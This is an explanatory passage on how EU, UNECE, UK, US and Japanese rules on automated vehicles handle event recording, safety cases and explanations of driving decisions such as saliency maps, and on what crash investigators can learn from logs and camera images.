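The EU has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists 17 kinds of event that the vehicle must record, including switching the system on or off, the start of emergency operation, a detected collision and an abandoned lane change. In its original wording, which the Commission amended in March 2026, each entry contains:

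- a flag for the type of event
- the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate"
- the date, the time and the GPS position
- a way to identify the software version that was running

The second item on this list comes closest to requiring an explanation. The recording clauses do not define "reason" or specify how the system should determine it. For a failed sensor, a fault code would probably be enough. If an end-to-end driving model starts an emergency stop, a separate program might record "pedestrian" because a detector found one, even if the model had reacted to something else. The clauses do not require a test of whether the recorded reason matches what the model reacted to.

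Ordinary braking is not on the list, so the recorder does not have to store anything if the car at the invented crossing stops gently for the red light.

The logged time only has to be accurate to within one second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. An investigator who compared the log with the traffic light's records might therefore be unable to tell whether the car crossed the line before the light turned red. The order of events within the log is more reliable, because the regulation requires it to be clear even when several events share a timestamp.

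If a vehicle has an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed around an impact, the regulation also requires that investigators can read the automated system's event flags from the 30 seconds before a crash along with the recorder's data. The clause does not include the reasons for the flagged events, and it replaces clock times with times relative to the crash trigger to protect the identity of the owner and user.

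### Two EU rules about causes

Two other clauses in the 2022 text concern the causes of a decision more directly. One says that if a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. An authority could look for such a weighting in the code of a conventional program, but a network trained on human driving might learn one without anybody having written it.

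A saliency map would be poor evidence of compliance. A bright spot on a pedestrian shows that she affected the planned path, but not whether her age did. An engineer could test this by changing her apparent age in a realistic image, keeping her position and movement the same, and comparing the planned paths. The performance requirements include the prohibition but do not prescribe such a test.

The other clause applies after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop because of a problem. It may drive on only when its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, so one of them must be able to identify the cause. This works well for a broken camera or the edge of the permitted area, but it is harder if the model stopped because of a shadow that no diagnostic program recognises.

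Passengers are entitled to less. The regulation requires that they receive "adequate information" wherever they need it for safe operation, and signals about major failures, but it does not require a reason for every manoeuvre.

### The safety case

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, which must each decide how to bring it into national law. A member that concludes it cannot adopt the rule notifies the forum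 in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Both texts are built around a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. In minutes published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a Japanese official said that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

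A manufacturer could use explanations as evidence in a safety case. For example, it might claim that its model stops in response to the colour of a traffic light, and support the claim with pairs of scenes in which only the colour changes. It might also submit heat maps, along with tests of their fidelity.

The published summary of the global rule, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), lists required testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads, but no method for explaining decisions. The draft guidance includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible, since a bad simulator could make an unsafe car look safe. A misleading saliency map could do the same, but the guidance's summary mentions no similar framework for judging explanations.

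Authorities can also detect danger without looking inside the model, using indicators that apply to any car, whatever model drives it. GlobalAutoRegs summarises results on such safety performance indicators that the European Commission submitted for a meeting in October 2026. Researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision had 0.832. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Yang and colleagues' map statistics, which predicted collisions of planned paths in other recordings.

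### Camera images and detected objects

The new UN rules also cover recorders. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* distinguishes time-stamped events, such as switching the system on, from continuous data stored around a trigger such as a collision. The continuous data include the vehicle's movements and information from its sensors.

In April 2026, the UN group responsible for recorders agreed to correct a blank field in the draft texts. The correction, published by UNECE, makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. These images could help explain a crash more than a stored heat map would. With the images, the same software and the model's other inputs, an investigator can run the model again, choose an explanation method and alter the scene. A heat map computed in the car would fix the method, the baseline and the output being explained in advance.

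The group has also discussed a February 2026 proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, listed in UNECE's *DSSAD* (2026), on "detected objects" and the precision of the recorded data. A record of detected objects, like the displays that outline objects for passengers, would show an investigator what the car had recognised, but not what affected its decision.

The meaning of "detected" is uncertain for an end-to-end model. A car may run a detector to draw pedestrians on the passengers' screen while a separate network plans the path directly from the images. The recorder could then list a pedestrian as detected even if that pedestrian had no effect on the planned path.

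### Japan's concern about end-to-end models

Japan has raised the problem most directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper for the same October 2026 meeting, Japan is concerned that people can see little of how end-to-end systems reach decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan also acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps.

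Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. It officially considers the opacity of these models a regulatory problem, but this is one government's position, and the summary does not mention saliency maps or any other remedy.

The Netherlands has proposed a different approach for a meeting later the same month. Manufacturers would need a management system for AI covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal is meant to avoid special test procedures for AI and a new approval after every model update. An auditor could then check how a company handles faults without understanding any single decision. Saliency maps, if used in such a system, would probably be one of the company's internal debugging tools.

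Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed requiring a simpler kind of explanation. If the system starts handing control to a person and then abandons the handover, the car would have to tell the person promptly and say why. A message such as "Your hands are not on the wheel" would be useful, and engineers can program it without interpreting a neural network.

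### The UK and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. These inspectors would have a use for explanations of a vehicle's behaviour, but the Act does not specify what form the explanations should take. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

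In the United States, NHTSA has relied on crash reports. Its 2021 order, amended in 2025, required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system had been active in the 30 seconds before impact. The form had fields for facts such as speed, road conditions and vehicle movements, and for a written account. A company could explain the cause in that account, but the order did not require an attribution from the driving model.

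NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, testing, behaviour after a crash, and data capture and reporting. None is titled "explanation", but several could cover it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, among other things, to record events automatically and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. These requirements do not apply directly to AI safety components in cars under EU type approval, which Article 2(2) leaves largely to existing vehicle laws. Under Articles 107 and 109, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

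The Act can influence future type-approval rules, but it does not itself require carmakers to supply a heat map. The requirement to make output interpretable does not specify a method, and a clear set of operating limits might satisfy it better than an explanation of single decisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and it must come from an organisation using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring, but not for driving a car. It also includes safety components for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category.

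A pedestrian hit by a driverless car therefore cannot use Article 86 to demand the reasons for the car's braking decision. She may still obtain evidence in other ways, such as through a product liability lawsuit.

### Official opinions on post-hoc methods

Some European bodies have commented specifically on explanation methods, but their opinions do not bind carmakers. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied an EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI to self-driving cars. It called for further research into new explanation methods for people inside and outside the vehicle, without endorsing heat maps. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross, for example, needs to know what the car will do next.

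Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is more sceptical. Its 2025 white paper on explainable AI examines whether post-hoc explanations are suitable for technical assessments. It is cautious partly because different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. An assessor who has only two conflicting maps cannot tell which to believe. The office also warns that post-hoc explanations can be manipulated.

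The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in its 2023 briefing on explainable AI that people may misinterpret a system's explanation or rely on the system too much because it provides one. The briefing covers AI and personal data in general, so it does not assess saliency maps for steering. Still, the experiments in which explanations made people believe a classifier's wrong answers support this warning.

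### What an investigator can learn

An investigator first needs to establish what the system detected, when, and what it did. The table compares the three kinds of evidence, on the assumption that the heat map and the object scores are faithful and explain one decision.

| Question | Heat map | Object score | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the automated system driving? | No | No | Yes |
| What did it detect? | No, only where the image affected the output | No, a person or detector supplies the objects | Only if it lists detected objects |
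| When did it react? | No | No | Yes, for the listed events |
| What did it do? | No | No | Yes, for the listed events |
| What affected the decision? | The place, but not the property | The object, if it is on the list | Only if the recorded reason is correct |
| Would it have acted differently without the pedestrian? | No | Yes, if the score comes from removing her realistically | No |

Suppose a car at the crossing fails to brake and hits the pedestrian. The log shows that the automated system was active, that it detected a collision at 14:03:22 and that no emergency operation started beforehand. It doesn't record whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned the wrong path.

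When a car fails to brake for a person, an investigator can check the camera images to see whether she was visible. If she was, the investigator can edit her out and rerun the model. If the planned path hardly changes, that suggests she had little influence on it. The investigator can then make her coat brighter or move her slightly to find out what would have made the car brake. A heat map may help in choosing which changes to try first.

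The rerun has to match the original drive closely, so the investigator needs the same software, the images as the model received them, and other inputs such as speed and route. If the model samples its paths at random, as Alpamayo 1 does, the investigator should compare many paths with and without the pedestrian.

She also needs access to the model, which may belong to a supplier rather than the carmaker. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have considered approving driving systems separately from the vehicles they go into. They list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible difficulties.

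Seven seconds of images cover the last 97 metres of an approach at 50 km/h. That may be enough to rerun a model that uses only a few recent frames. A model with a longer memory would start the rerun without what it had stored earlier in the drive, so it might brake in the laboratory when it had not braked on the road.
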